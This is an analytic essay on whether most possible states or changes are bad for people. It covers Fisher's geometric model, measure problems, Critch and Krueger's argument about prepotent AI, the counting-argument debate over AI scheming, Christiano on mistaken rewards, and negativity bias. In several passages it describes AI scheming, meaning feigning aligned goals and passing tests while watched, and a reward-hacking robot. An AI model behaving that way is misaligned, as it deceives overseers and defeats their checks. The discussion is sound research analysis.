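Suppose an organism has 100 traits and is a distance of 1 from its optimum. A mutation of size 0.02 helps about 46% of the time, one of size 0.2 about 16% of the time, and one of size 0.6 only about 0.1% of the time. With three traits, the same mutations would help about 50%, 45% and 35% of the time. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) gives the rule of thumb that a mutation in a complex organism with *n* traits has an appreciable chance of helping only if its size is less than 1/√*n* of the distance to the optimum. For 100 traits, that is a tenth of the distance.

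The chance that a mutation helps depends on the organism's starting point as much as on the size of the step. If the organism started ten times as far from the optimum, the mutation of size 0.6 would help about 38% of the time, because a badly adapted organism can improve in more directions.

Fisher noted that the moving point could represent the environment instead of the organism. He expected slow changes in climate to harm most species, whether the climate became warmer or cooler, wetter or drier. For people, *n* would be the number of conditions that matter, *d* how far someone's circumstances are from the best ones, and *r* the size of a change. A large random change would probably hurt someone with good health, a secure home and close friends, but it would have a better chance of helping a prisoner in a labour camp.

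This asymmetry has a different source from the one in the product model. In Fisher's formula, an improvement in one trait can make up for a loss in another, so a single failure need not ruin everything. Most large changes do harm because the organism is already near the best values and can easily move past or away from them. Step 4 can therefore hold to some extent even where goods substitute for one another, if people are already doing fairly well.

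But a change that is almost always harmful need not do much harm. In the example with 100 traits, a typical mutation of size 0.6 leaves the organism about 17% further from its optimum. How much harm that does depends on how quickly fitness falls with distance, which Fisher's formula doesn't specify. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher also didn't say how common mutations of each size are. His formula gives the chance that a change of a given size will help, so it can't by itself show what share of all changes are harmful.

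Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects every trait, whereas most changes to an environment, such as a new road or a tax cut, directly alter only a few things. The formula's result can still hold when a change affects only one trait. Moving one trait by *r* helps if the move is in the right direction and the trait is more than *r*/2 from its best value. If the organism's 100 traits miss their best values by amounts that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving a randomly chosen trait by 0.2 again helps about 16% of the time. Someone who knows which trait is furthest off, and in which direction, can do far better.

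### How well the model fits real mutations

Biologists have tested Fisher's model mainly on microbes, because they can follow many generations of them and measure their fitness. Its broadest predictions have held up well. Tenaillon reports that microbes tend to become less fit as they accumulate mutations, as expected if harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones. He also describes experiments on viruses that infect bacteria, where up to 20% of mutations were helpful in extremely unfit strains but researchers detected none in very fit strains.

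Two other studies also suggest that organisms far from their optimum have more to gain. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* followed bacteria descended from six founders whose protein-making machinery had defects of differing severity. It found 27 mutations specific to that machinery in the descendants of three founders and none in the descendants of the other three. The less fit a founder was, the more such mutations its descendants had. The correlation was −0.993, which is close to a perfect straight line, but it rests on only six founders.

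*Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compared flu viruses exposed to the drug oseltamivir with unexposed ones. The drug makes the virus's old traits less suitable, which should move it further from its optimum. The average fitness gain from a helpful mutation was 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages just touch, so the evidence for a difference is not overwhelming.

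The model does worse at describing how particular mutations combine. Blanquart and Bataillon (2015), in *Epistasis and the structure of fitness landscapes*, fitted a broad class of models that includes Fisher's to 26 experimental data sets from nine biological systems, including viruses, bacteria, fungi and flies. Each set recorded the fitness of organisms with different combinations of the same mutations. The models could often reproduce the average effect of a mutation and how much the effects varied, but they gave a plausible account of the full pattern in only three of the nine systems.

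Fitness can be less smooth than Fisher assumed. *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway* found strong interactions and a rugged surface in a system whose traits researchers could identify and measure. According to *Epistasis decreases with increasing antibiotic pressure but not temperature*, Fisher's model predicts that random mutations interact as much on average in a stressful environment as in a mild one, but their interactions weakened as the antibiotic dose rose.

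These tests have their own weakness, because experiments cover only a tiny, unrepresentative sample of possible mutations. Using simulated landscapes, Brooks, Desai and Carlson (2026) found in *Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes* that selecting mutations that had occurred as a population adapted usually made a landscape look smoother, with fewer separate peaks, than a random sample would. Blanquart and Bataillon tried to allow for this by simulating how each experiment had obtained its mutations.

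Two of the model's simplifications matter especially for people. The first is the assumption that fitness falls gradually as an organism moves away from the optimum. Blanquart and Bataillon had to leave out three lethal combinations of mutations because Fisher's model can't easily account for them. Human environments contain similar sudden drops. When oxygen is already low enough to make someone dizzy, a small further fall can kill them. Near such a drop, a small change can be disastrous, although the formula gives it almost even odds of helping.

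The second simplification is that there is only one optimum, which *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* lists among the model's basic assumptions. But people can live well as farmers or as city dwellers, alone or in large families, and under quite different customs, so a large change that takes someone away from one good way of life may bring them close to another. An emigrant who changes country, language and work all at once may end up at least as well off as before. Fisher's formula leaves out this possibility, so it may exaggerate the danger of large changes in how people live. It is less likely to exaggerate the danger of large changes in the air they breathe, because no very different mixture of gases would suit them just as well.

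## What "most possible states" means when futures are not drawn at random

Fisher's odds apply to steps in a random direction, and the calculations for 20 conditions apply to states picked at random. The harm predicted in step 4 comes from powerful processes that disregard people's needs, and these processes don't necessarily pick states at random. Critch and Krueger defend step 4, as it applies to human survival, in their Human Fragility Argument.

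### The Human Fragility Argument

The argument is about AI that Critch and Krueger call *prepotent*. Deploying a prepotent AI system or technology would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. People could not then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try, though they might be able to alter its form. The term also covers many separate AI systems whose combined effect nobody can stop.

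A prepotent system doesn't have to be smarter than people at everything. Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough: outdoing the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, copying itself too fast for people to respond, and persuading nations to give up control of their resources. They compare a system that copies itself this fast to a virus, which can kill a large animal by getting past its immune system.

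They then list physical conditions that people need to survive: oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of many poisons, complex foods that they can digest, and radiation, air pressure and temperature within certain limits. A big enough change in any of these would kill everyone. Machines can work in a much wider range of conditions, including under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only with the help of machines. A factory owner who poisons the local air has to breathe it too, but an AI system could keep running in air that would kill people.

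Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but they argue that there are many routes and that changes which are harmless at first can add up. If there were 100 independent ways for a prepotent system to make the Earth uninhabitable, each with a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 87%.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" states the premise this way: "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity." The paper infers that a prepotent system deployed with no effort to make it safe would probably bring about one of those states. It argues that an arbitrarily generated prepotent system would most likely be deadly to people, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be.

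The comparison with planets is weaker than it looks, partly because an AI system would start from the Earth, where all the conditions already hold. To make the Earth uninhabitable, it would have to change at least one of them a great deal. This is why it matters that nobody could stop a prepotent system, since even a slow change will eventually push a condition outside the range people can tolerate if it never stops.

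The second reason is that nobody sets out to build an arbitrary AI system. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this and write that the danger depends on the distribution from which the system is drawn, meaning which systems people might build and how likely each one is. That distribution depends on how much effort people put into safety. They do not estimate how much effort would be enough, and they cite research that supports different conclusions. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. Studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident.

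### Why "most" needs a weighting

The claim that most states are deadly also runs into the *measure problem*. There are infinitely many possible states, so nobody can count the good ones and the bad ones. Someone has to decide how much weight each group of states gets, and different ways of describing the same states suggest different weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is a randomly chosen cube to have sides of six inches or less? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to one square foot, and a six-inch cube has faces of a quarter of a square foot. If all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Each answer follows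 from the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

Temperature raises the same problem. Suppose the possible temperatures run from 1 to 10,000 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and call the band from 0 to 40 °C tolerable. The tolerable share depends on which quantity is divided into equal steps:

| Quantity divided into equal steps | Share between 0 and 40 °C |
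|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.4% |
| Logarithm of temperature | 1.5% |
| Heat radiated, which rises with the fourth power of temperature | 0.00004% |

The largest share is more than 30,000 times the smallest, although all three describe the same band. All three are small, but if each temperature is weighted by how much time people spend at it, nearly all the weight falls inside the band, because people heat their homes and avoid extreme heat.

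The upper limit of 10,000 kelvin is also arbitrary. Raising it to a million would cut the first share to 0.004%. With no upper limit, any finite band would have a share of zero, however wide it was. Philosophers have met the same problem in debating whether the laws of physics are suspiciously well suited to life. Barnes (2020) describes the objection that probabilities spread evenly over an infinite range cannot add up to 100%, and so cannot show that a life-permitting universe is improbable.

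The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that equivalent statements of a problem give the same answer. Sometimes only one weighting passes this test. For the cubes, giving equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of size would produce the same answer for lengths, areas and volumes. But the factory's cubes can be as small as you like, so the logarithm has no lower limit and the weights again can't add up to one.

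The claim that "most states are bad" still has meaning, but it is incomplete until someone specifies how to weight the states. It can help predict what will happen only if the weighting reflects how the states come about.

### The comparison with entropy

Some people who think AI is very dangerous take a weighting of possible states from thermodynamics. If 100 gas molecules move around a box at random, the chance of finding them all in the left half at a given moment is about one in 10^30, because far more arrangements have the molecules spread throughout the box. The *entropy* of a state reflects how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with it, so the spread-out gas has high entropy and the gas squeezed into one half has low entropy.

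In the thermodynamic version of the argument, states in which people live well are rare among all possible states, like those in which all the gas in a box is in one half. A powerful AI system with arbitrary values would steer the world into an arbitrary state, which would almost certainly be bad.

The analogy does explain why good states need upkeep. If people stop maintaining a house, the roof leaks and the pipes burst, because a house can be broken in many more ways than it can be sound. The box of gas also shows that an outcome can be too rare to happen in practice, even though no law of physics rules it out.

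But physicists have experimental evidence for the weighting they use, and nobody has a comparable experiment for possible futures. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the particles are distinguishable, there are four arrangements, and they share a state in two of them. Swapping two identical photons makes no difference, so there are only three arrangements, and the photons share a state in two of them. Two electrons can never share a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could have worked out from first principles which way of counting fits which particles.

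Low entropy is also different from being good for people. If the Earth froze to near absolute zero, its entropy would be far lower than it is now, and everyone would be dead. The law that entropy never falls holds only for isolated systems, so it doesn't apply to the Earth by itself, which takes in sunlight and gives off heat. A refrigerator, for example, lowers the entropy of its contents by releasing heat into the kitchen.

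The most important difference is that gas molecules have no goal, whereas an AI system with an objective steers towards particular states. It can make very rare states common, whether they are good or bad. A system that turned all the world's iron into identical bolts would create a great deal of order, but it would be disastrous for people who need bridges and hospitals. The gas analogy therefore fits neglect better than optimisation.

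### Aircraft, sewers and leaded petrol

The strongest objection to step 4 also rests on steering. Very few of the ways to shape a piece of metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers look for the shapes that fly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to their essay on missing the best futures. They add that only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but flight has evolved more than once. Similarly, billions of people own a working mobile phone, even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* article observes, a phone works only if its size, materials and arrangement are just right.

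The rarity of a state is a poor guide to how often it will occur when something selects for it. Selection can happen without anyone wanting the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that few people in history have tried to make the whole world richer, but it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago because both sides can gain when people trade for their own benefit. However, they argue that reaching a rare state without aiming for it would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something like trade or natural selection explained it.

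The historical record mostly supports the objection. Over the past two centuries, people have changed their environment more than ever before, and global life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to more than 70. Sewers, clean water, vaccines and more reliable food supplies account for much of the rise. Random changes of the same size would almost certainly have been a disaster, but the people who made these changes were trying to prevent disease and hunger, and they could usually tell whether they were succeeding.

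The same period also brought serious harms, many of them from changes that achieved their purpose. From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. It worked, but the exhaust exposed people to lead for decades and damaged children's brains. Drivers could hear an engine knock but couldn't see a child lose a few IQ points. The companies selected fuel that made engines run smoothly, and for a long time there was hardly any selection against lead exposure.

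People may design each part of a system carefully without anyone designing the whole. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from competing firms' automated trading. Each firm had presumably built its software to make money, and none had chosen the crash.

History is an imperfect guide to prepotent AI, because people have usually been able to correct their mistakes. For example, countries agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, and this was early enough to prevent the worst damage. By definition, nobody could stop or reverse the changes a prepotent system made, so a harm that people noticed after 14 years would be permanent unless the system itself corrected it. The historical record is also one-sided, because it can't include a change that killed everyone.

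The objection also doesn't show that people will reach the very best futures. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After considering how people might aim for good futures, or trade with others who do, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

### Counting arguments about AI

AI researchers have had a similar dispute about AI systems themselves. A *counting argument* about AI infers that a type of system is likely because many possible systems are of that type. The best-known example concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can later pursue its own. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on scheming, describes the argument this way: many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, and so to do well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme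 needs fairly specific goals to do as well. More of the possible systems would therefore be schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond by using the same argument to reach a conclusion that researchers know to be false. A neural network is a program controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually to reduce the program's errors on a set of examples. A network can get the examples right by learning the general rule behind them, or it can overfit, which means getting the examples right but almost everything else wrong. Since far more possible networks overfit than learn the rule, the argument implies that training should nearly always produce an overfitted network.

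The test case is a network trained on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the mathematical functions that answer the 992 problems correctly, only about one in 10^185,000,000 also gets more than half of the others right. But trained networks do learn to answer problems they haven't seen.

Belrose and Pope describe how Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately built bad networks by rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many had weights very similar to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training therefore strongly favours some networks over others, so counting them all as equally likely predicts its results badly.

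Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for both arguments, and conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example alone can't justify a figure that low, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They also argue that what researchers know about training is evidence against scheming, but they discuss it only briefly.

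Critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training selects a setting of a network's numbers, and many settings can produce the same behaviour. If a network has 1,000 adjustable bits, a simple rule that uses 100 of them leaves 900 free, so 2^900 settings implement it. A memorised list that uses 800 bits leaves 200 free, so only 2^200 settings implement it. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will learn simple rules, as they do. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, is among those who defend corrected counting arguments like this one.

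Another reply is that researchers can catch overfitting by testing a network on new problems, but a capable schemer would pass those tests too, because almost any goal would give it a reason to answer correctly while people were watching. If so, passing ordinary tests is weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting.

Both sides can accept that networks generalise and still disagree about what to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to the variable that explains the others. For example, if a machine in the cube factory sets the length of each side, we should treat all lengths as equally likely, and the answer is 1/2. To apply this rule to AI, we would have to decide whether a system's goals explain its behaviour or are just a convenient summary of it. Belrose and Pope take the second view, so they reject counting goals even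 under Huemer's rule.

The dispute resumed in May 2026 with *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post that applies a problem related to the cube problem to AI goals. One reader answered that friendly goals are rare under almost any weighting not tailored to favour them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave an example. A vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but animals that intelligent often have them. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, which should matter less the less the count reflects how developers train AI.

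This middle position seems right. Suppose a chemist's storeroom holds 1,000 unlabelled bottles, and 990 contain poison. A visitor who finds one of them on a table and knows nothing else about it shouldn't drink from it. But if she asked the chemist for water and he chose the bottle, her risk depends on whether he can tell the bottles apart and wishes her well, and hardly at all on how many contain poison.

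### Strength and indifference

Step 4 holds only for processes that are both strong and indifferent to welfare. If a process can push many conditions far from where they are now, and nothing about it tends to keep them within the ranges people can tolerate, then the rarity of good states is a serious reason to expect harm.

Natural processes aren't directed at helping or harming people, but they have rarely changed the whole Earth quickly enough to threaten everyone. Critch and Krueger note that natural events have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. They apply a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which says that an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. This puts the chance of natural extinction in the next century at about 1 in 102. Human industry changes the Earth much faster, but the people who run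 it need the same air, water and food as everyone else. A prepotent AI system could be more powerful than industry without sharing those needs.

An AI system could be more or less indifferent to people. Developers don't want to die, and customers won't keep paying for a system that visibly hurts them, so both have reasons to select against indifference. These pressures work best on harms that people notice in time and can trace to their cause. Other harms can last for decades, as those from leaded petrol did.

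Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by methods like today's would have preferences very different from ours, and that once they were more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* rejects this argument as not based on evidence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, such a system's aims would have almost no connection to the conditions people need, and the rarity of good states would matter a great deal. If their critics are right, the danger comes mainly from whichever conditions a mostly well-meant system still leaves out.

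## Whether harms are also larger than benefits

If a mostly well-meant system neglects one condition that people need, the damage depends on how much they can lose from that failure and whether gains elsewhere can make up for it. We can't determine either by counting good and bad states. The asymmetry of size is the claim that human life is like the earlier buffet example, where one deadly dish in 100 outweighed all the pleasant ones.

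### Losses nobody can reverse

Death is the clearest case because it can't be reversed, whereas a guest who picks a dull dish can choose a better one the next day. Reversible harms and benefits can pass, but the risk of an irreversible harm accumulates. If a guest ate one random dish a day from a fresh buffet of the same kind, with a 1% chance of death each time, her chance of surviving a year would be about 2.6% (0.99^365), however much she enjoyed the meals.

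Some benefits last too. Someone who learns to read rarely forgets how. But death ends even these benefits, and no benefit makes a person permanently safe from death.

The harm of death is harder to measure. On the comparative view of harm, death harms a person by depriving them of the welfare they would otherwise have had. A woman who dies at 30 may lose 50 good years, which is far more than any dinner could give her. But a surgeon who saves her life at 30 gives her the same 50 years, so the harm of killing her equals the benefit of saving her. The harm is possible far more often, because almost anyone can be killed on a given day but very few people need their lives saved.

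### When equal gains and losses don't cancel

Even when gains and losses are reversible, a loss can lower welfare more than a gain of the same size raises it. Suppose a farming family's welfare is the square root of the number of sacks of grain it has. With 100 sacks, its welfare is 10. Gaining 50 sacks would raise its welfare by about 2.2, to 12.2, while losing 50 would lower it by about 2.9, to 7.1. If a coin toss decided between them, the family would still have 100 sacks on average, but its average welfare would be about 9.7.

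This happens because the curve is *concave*, meaning that each extra sack adds less welfare than the one before. Jensen's inequality states the general rule. For any concave function *u* and any uncertain quantity *X*,

*E*[*u*(*X*)] ≤ *u*(*E*[*X*])

where *E* stands for the average. In words, the average welfare from a gamble is never higher than the welfare from receiving the gamble's average result for certain.

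Tolerance ranges also produce concave curves. Suppose a room is best at 20 °C, and welfare falls with the square of the distance from that temperature: 100 − (*T* − 20)². At 18 °C, welfare is 96. Warming the room by two degrees adds 4 points, and cooling it by two degrees takes away 12. At 20 °C, any change in temperature reduces welfare. The closer conditions are to the best value, the less people can gain from a change, and the larger the loss from a step away is relative to the gain from an equal step toward it.

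Far outside the range, the effect reverses. A man without a coat at −20 °C is already dying, so another 30 degrees of cold would make him only slightly worse off, while 30 degrees of warmth would save him. A coin toss between the two is an excellent bet for him. Concavity is therefore a reason for caution when people are doing fairly well, but a much weaker one when they are in desperate situations.

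Diminishing returns also don't make harms a special category. Woodard points out in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* (2022) that diminishing returns mean it takes more resources to benefit people who are better off, but give no particular importance to the line between goods and bads. The farming family, for example, could lose 50 sacks and still have a good life.

### Why natural selection might have made pain stronger

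Many people would refuse five minutes of the worst pain they have ever felt in exchange for five minutes of their greatest pleasure. A common explanation is that one predator can end an animal's life, while one meal adds only a little to its chances of survival. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, reports a version by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which an organism can lose all its future reproduction in a single event, but can gain at most a chance of starting one pregnancy or a quick rise in status that may attract mates later. If the strength of a feeling reflects what is at stake for reproduction, the worst pains should be stronger than the best pleasures.

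Even for a very successful male animal, the worst single event is larger than the best one. A male with dozens of offspring does gain more over the average than a dead one loses. But *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that he has to mate many times to have those offspring, whereas he dies only once and would then lose many later matings.

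The researcher Katja Grace makes the more basic objection that good and bad outcomes are relative. If an animal meets a snake, avoiding the bite is exactly as good as being bitten is bad. We call the bite terrible and the escape normal because we treat not being bitten as the default. The explanation therefore has to account for why the default is where it is.

Whether the harms add up to more than the benefits depends on what feels neutral. Suppose a snake bites an animal on one morning out of 100, doing 100 units of harm, and nothing happens on the other mornings. If an uneventful morning feels neutral, the total over the 100 mornings is −100. But if the animal feels each morning relative to the average, which is −1, each uneventful morning feels like +1 and the bite like −99, so the total is zero. Pain is much stronger than pleasure in both cases, but in the second it is rare enough for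 the two to balance.

Grace thinks the default is probably close to what an animal can expect, so that good and bad feelings roughly balanced in the environment where they evolved. People have since moved towards things they like, such as longer lives and less disease, which would leave them with more joy than suffering. She acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why feelings should track expectations, and that it may not cover the many animals that die soon after birth.

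### Christiano's argument from mistaken rewards

In *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020), the AI safety researcher Christiano accepts that predators and accidents are part of the explanation, but he thinks another cause is at least as important. He identifies it by comparing animals with AI systems that learn from rewards.

1. Someone who trains such a system will sometimes give it the wrong reward.
2. If the reward for some harmless behaviour is too low, the system avoids that behaviour. This costs little, as long as such mistakes are uncommon and the system has other ways to do well.
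3. If the reward for some useless or harmful behaviour is too high, the system seeks that behaviour out. A mistake that was very rare at first can come to dominate what it does.
4. Natural selection shaped the rewards of animals under the same conditions. Animals that found ways to feel wonderful without surviving or reproducing left fewer descendants, so selection favoured safeguards such as boredom and a dislike of meaningless pleasure.
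5. Animals don't go looking for ways to suffer, so there was no similar pressure for safeguards against extreme pain in unusual situations.
6. It is therefore harder to make a human life extremely good, and keep it so, than to make it extremely bad.

A cleaning robot shows the difference between steps 2 and 3. If it wrongly loses points for crossing a blue rug, one rug stays dusty. If it earns points for every gram of dust it picks up, it may learn to empty its bag onto the floor and clean up the same dust all day.

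One reader of the post argued that step 2 depends on what the world is like. If only a few behaviours lead to success, wrongly penalising them is a disaster, and if small wins are common but big ones are rare, an overly cautious creature will miss the big ones. Christiano replied that overrating a behaviour still differs from wrongly penalising one, because a creature will seek out an overrated behaviour even if it was rare to begin with. That seems right for creatures that maximise their reward, but undue punishment can still do harm, since an animal that felt intense pain whenever it mated would leave no descendants.

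Another reader doubted that the safeguards in step 4 work well, because people spend large sums on luxuries and their evenings watching television when they could be raising more children. A possible answer is that technology has changed human life too quickly for selection to keep up.

Step 5 raises the question of why extreme pain exists at all, because pain that leaves an animal unable to move can't help it escape. One suggestion was that selection doesn't favor strong pain over extreme pain if both lead to the same avoidance. There may also be no simple mutation that caps the worst pain without dulling useful pain. Both guesses are plausible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence to decide between them.

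Christiano is fairly hopeful, because the safeguards only had to stop our ancestors from finding loopholes, and future people will be much more capable. He thinks very good lives are difficult to create but probably possible, and that some of our intuitions about pleasure and pain may mislead us about a world where people can get around those safeguards. He thinks it possible but unlikely that selection produced a limit to happiness that nobody can ever overcome.

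### Is bad stronger than good?

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed studies of emotion, relationships, learning and many other topics in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*. They concluded that a bad event generally has a greater psychological effect than an equally good one.

One study interviewed lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents, about a year after the event. The winners were no happier than a comparison group, while the accident victims were less happy. In thought experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people expected to be more upset at losing a sum of money than pleased at gaining it. In a study of everyday life, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable later effect.

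Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad. The money experiments avoid this problem because $50 is the same amount whether gained or lost. Diminishing returns can't explain the result. If welfare were the square root of wealth, someone with $100,000 would lose only about 0.025% more welfare from losing $50 than they would gain from winning it.

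Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), divide the bias into four kinds:

- Bad events have more effect than equally large good ones.
- Bad events get worse faster as they approach than good events get better.
- A mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts.
- People have more varied words and ideas for bad things than for good ones.

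They consider the effect of mixtures the strongest. A cockroach that touches a good meal ruins it, but touching a plate of cockroaches with even the most delicious food wouldn't make them appetising. They use an example about money to distinguish this effect from the first kind of bias. If someone finds losing $100 as bad as winning $150 is good, the first kind of bias explains why the two sums differ. But if that person would also be unhappy to lose $100 and win $150 together, the mixture must have a further effect, because the two feelings should have cancelled out.

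This doesn't imply that life is mostly bad. Rozin and Royzman cite extensive evidence of biases in the other direction, and say that good events are much more common than bad ones. Baumeister and colleagues also think many good events can outweigh a single bad one. In a later British Psychological Society interview, *‘Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things’*, a member of Baumeister's team said that several researchers had looked since 2001 for genuine exceptions to the rule that bad is stronger than good, but had found none.

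Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, suggests that the rule lacks exceptions because it is too vague to have any. Corns mainly objects to the word "stronger". Baumeister and colleagues count both slower and faster processing of bad information as signs of strength, so neither result can test the rule.

"Good" and "bad" are unclear too. A colleague's comment pointing out a mistake in a draft is unpleasant to read but useful, and the rule doesn't specify whether it counts as good or bad. The rule also applies only to good and bad events of equal size, so if a bad event has a larger effect, a critic can always reply that it must have been a larger event.

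Corns also offers other explanations for many of the findings. An insult from a partner may hurt a relationship more than a hug helps it because people expect hugs but not insults. Learning that someone lies may change our opinion of them more than learning that they are kind because it is more informative. If so, an informative good trait, such as brilliance, should sometimes count for more than an uninformative bad one, such as clumsiness. In response to the claim that trauma has no positive counterpart, Corns suggests epiphanies and revelations as candidates.

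Corns would replace the general rule with narrower, testable claims, such as that people remember events they judge to be bad better than those they judge to be good. This is a fair criticism of the rule as a law of psychology, but some individual findings still hold, including the one about equal sums of money. Most of the evidence also measures something other than welfare. For example, an insult that someone remembers for ten years did not necessarily harm them more than a half-forgotten happy holiday benefited them.

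### Whether ill-being mirrors well-being

To compare the worst harms with the best benefits, we also need to know what is bad for people in itself. Philosophers call this *ill-being*, and they have written much less about it than about what is good for people. Shelly Kagan argues in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014) that they were wrong to assume a theory of one supplies a theory of the other.

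Woodard illustrates the problem with a man called Ash, who loves chocolate but one day can't taste it. His life is worse without the pleasure, but only because something good is missing. A woman called Laila breaks her arm, and the pain makes her life worse than if she had felt nothing. If all harms were like Ash's, the worst possible life would be an empty one, and no life could be worse than not existing. The asymmetry of size is much more alarming if some harms are like Laila's.

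Nearly everyone accepts that some harms are larger than benefits, but theories of welfare differ about which. Mathison (2018) examines these theories in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* and finds that few are symmetrical.

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is good for people and pain is bad for them. Mathison argues that some pains, such as the pain of torture, are more intense than any pleasure people can feel. A massage stops being pleasant after a while, but each additional burning match makes the pain worse. He also claims that a pain lowers welfare more than an equally intense pleasure raises it.

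Woodard is less sure that anyone can test the claim about weight. We would have to match a pleasure and a pain in intensity before judging their value. He imagines half an hour in a warm bath and an equally intense half hour of being cold, and can't tell whether adding both to his life would make it better or worse. He also suspects that when he judges the two to be equally intense, he is already judging their value.

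For desire theories, Mathison prefers to say that the bad consists in getting what one is averse to, as when someone who dreads being alone ends up alone. The more obvious candidate is an unfulfilled desire, but a woman who would love to win the lottery, and doesn't, seems to have missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm. *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood, 2022) also addresses what is bad for people on a desire theory. On Mathison's version, whether harms are larger than benefits depends on whether people's strongest aversions are stronger than their strongest desires.

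On objective-list theories, the answer differs for each item on the list. Mathison thinks that autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, has no opposite that is bad in itself, so someone who lacks it altogether misses out on a good but suffers no further harm. Achievement does have a bad opposite, and knowledge has several opposites, only some of which are bad in themselves.

Some theories also attach conditions to the good that don't suit the bad. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that welfare consists in being happy while informed and autonomous. A man who is happy only because his wife hides her affairs from him isn't informed, so he would fail this test. But if someone falsely tells him that his wife has died, his grief is surely bad for him, though he is misinformed. If Mathison is right about such cases, happiness has to meet several conditions to count in full and misery doesn't,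 so the asymmetry of number also appears within the theory of welfare.

Mathison thinks most plausible theories fit the intuition that a life can go badly more easily than it can go well. Autonomy is a partial exception, because a person deprived of it loses at most the good it would have provided.

### Stronger suffering, or more urgent suffering

People who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme torture may think either that suffering is by nature more intense than happiness can be, or that preventing suffering matters more morally, whatever its intensity. Tomasik rejects the first view and defends the second.

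He accepts that the worst pains of evolved animals are stronger than their best pleasures, but sees no reason why this must be true of every possible mind. Many processes in suffering have a counterpart in happiness. Pain makes an animal withdraw and teaches it to avoid what it did, while pleasure makes it continue and teaches it to repeat what it did. Someone could perhaps design a mind whose greatest joy was as intense as the pain of torture.

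Tomasik then imagines a button that would create three people, one tortured and two in bliss of the same intensity. He thinks it is obvious that nobody should press it. He argues that a person in agony would give up any future happiness to make the pain stop, so later happiness can't compensate them at that moment. Some readers replied that a person in extreme bliss might likewise accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. Tomasik's position therefore depends on choosing to side with the person in agony, and he acknowledges that no impartial standpoint can settle that choice.

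The philosopher Toby Ord objects to giving suffering extra moral weight, and Woodard considers his objection powerful but not decisive. Suppose a hungry woman stays to watch the end of a film. Her hunger lowers her welfare by 2 points and the film raises it by 3, so staying is better for her. If suffering counts double morally, her choice makes the world worse by 1 point, although it benefits her and affects nobody else. With this weighting, a change could make everyone better off and still count as morally worse.

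This dispute is about what people ought to do, or which outcomes are morally better. How much extra moral weight someone gives suffering, if any, doesn't determine whether they believe the worst harms are larger than the best benefits or equal to them in size.

### One part in 10^22

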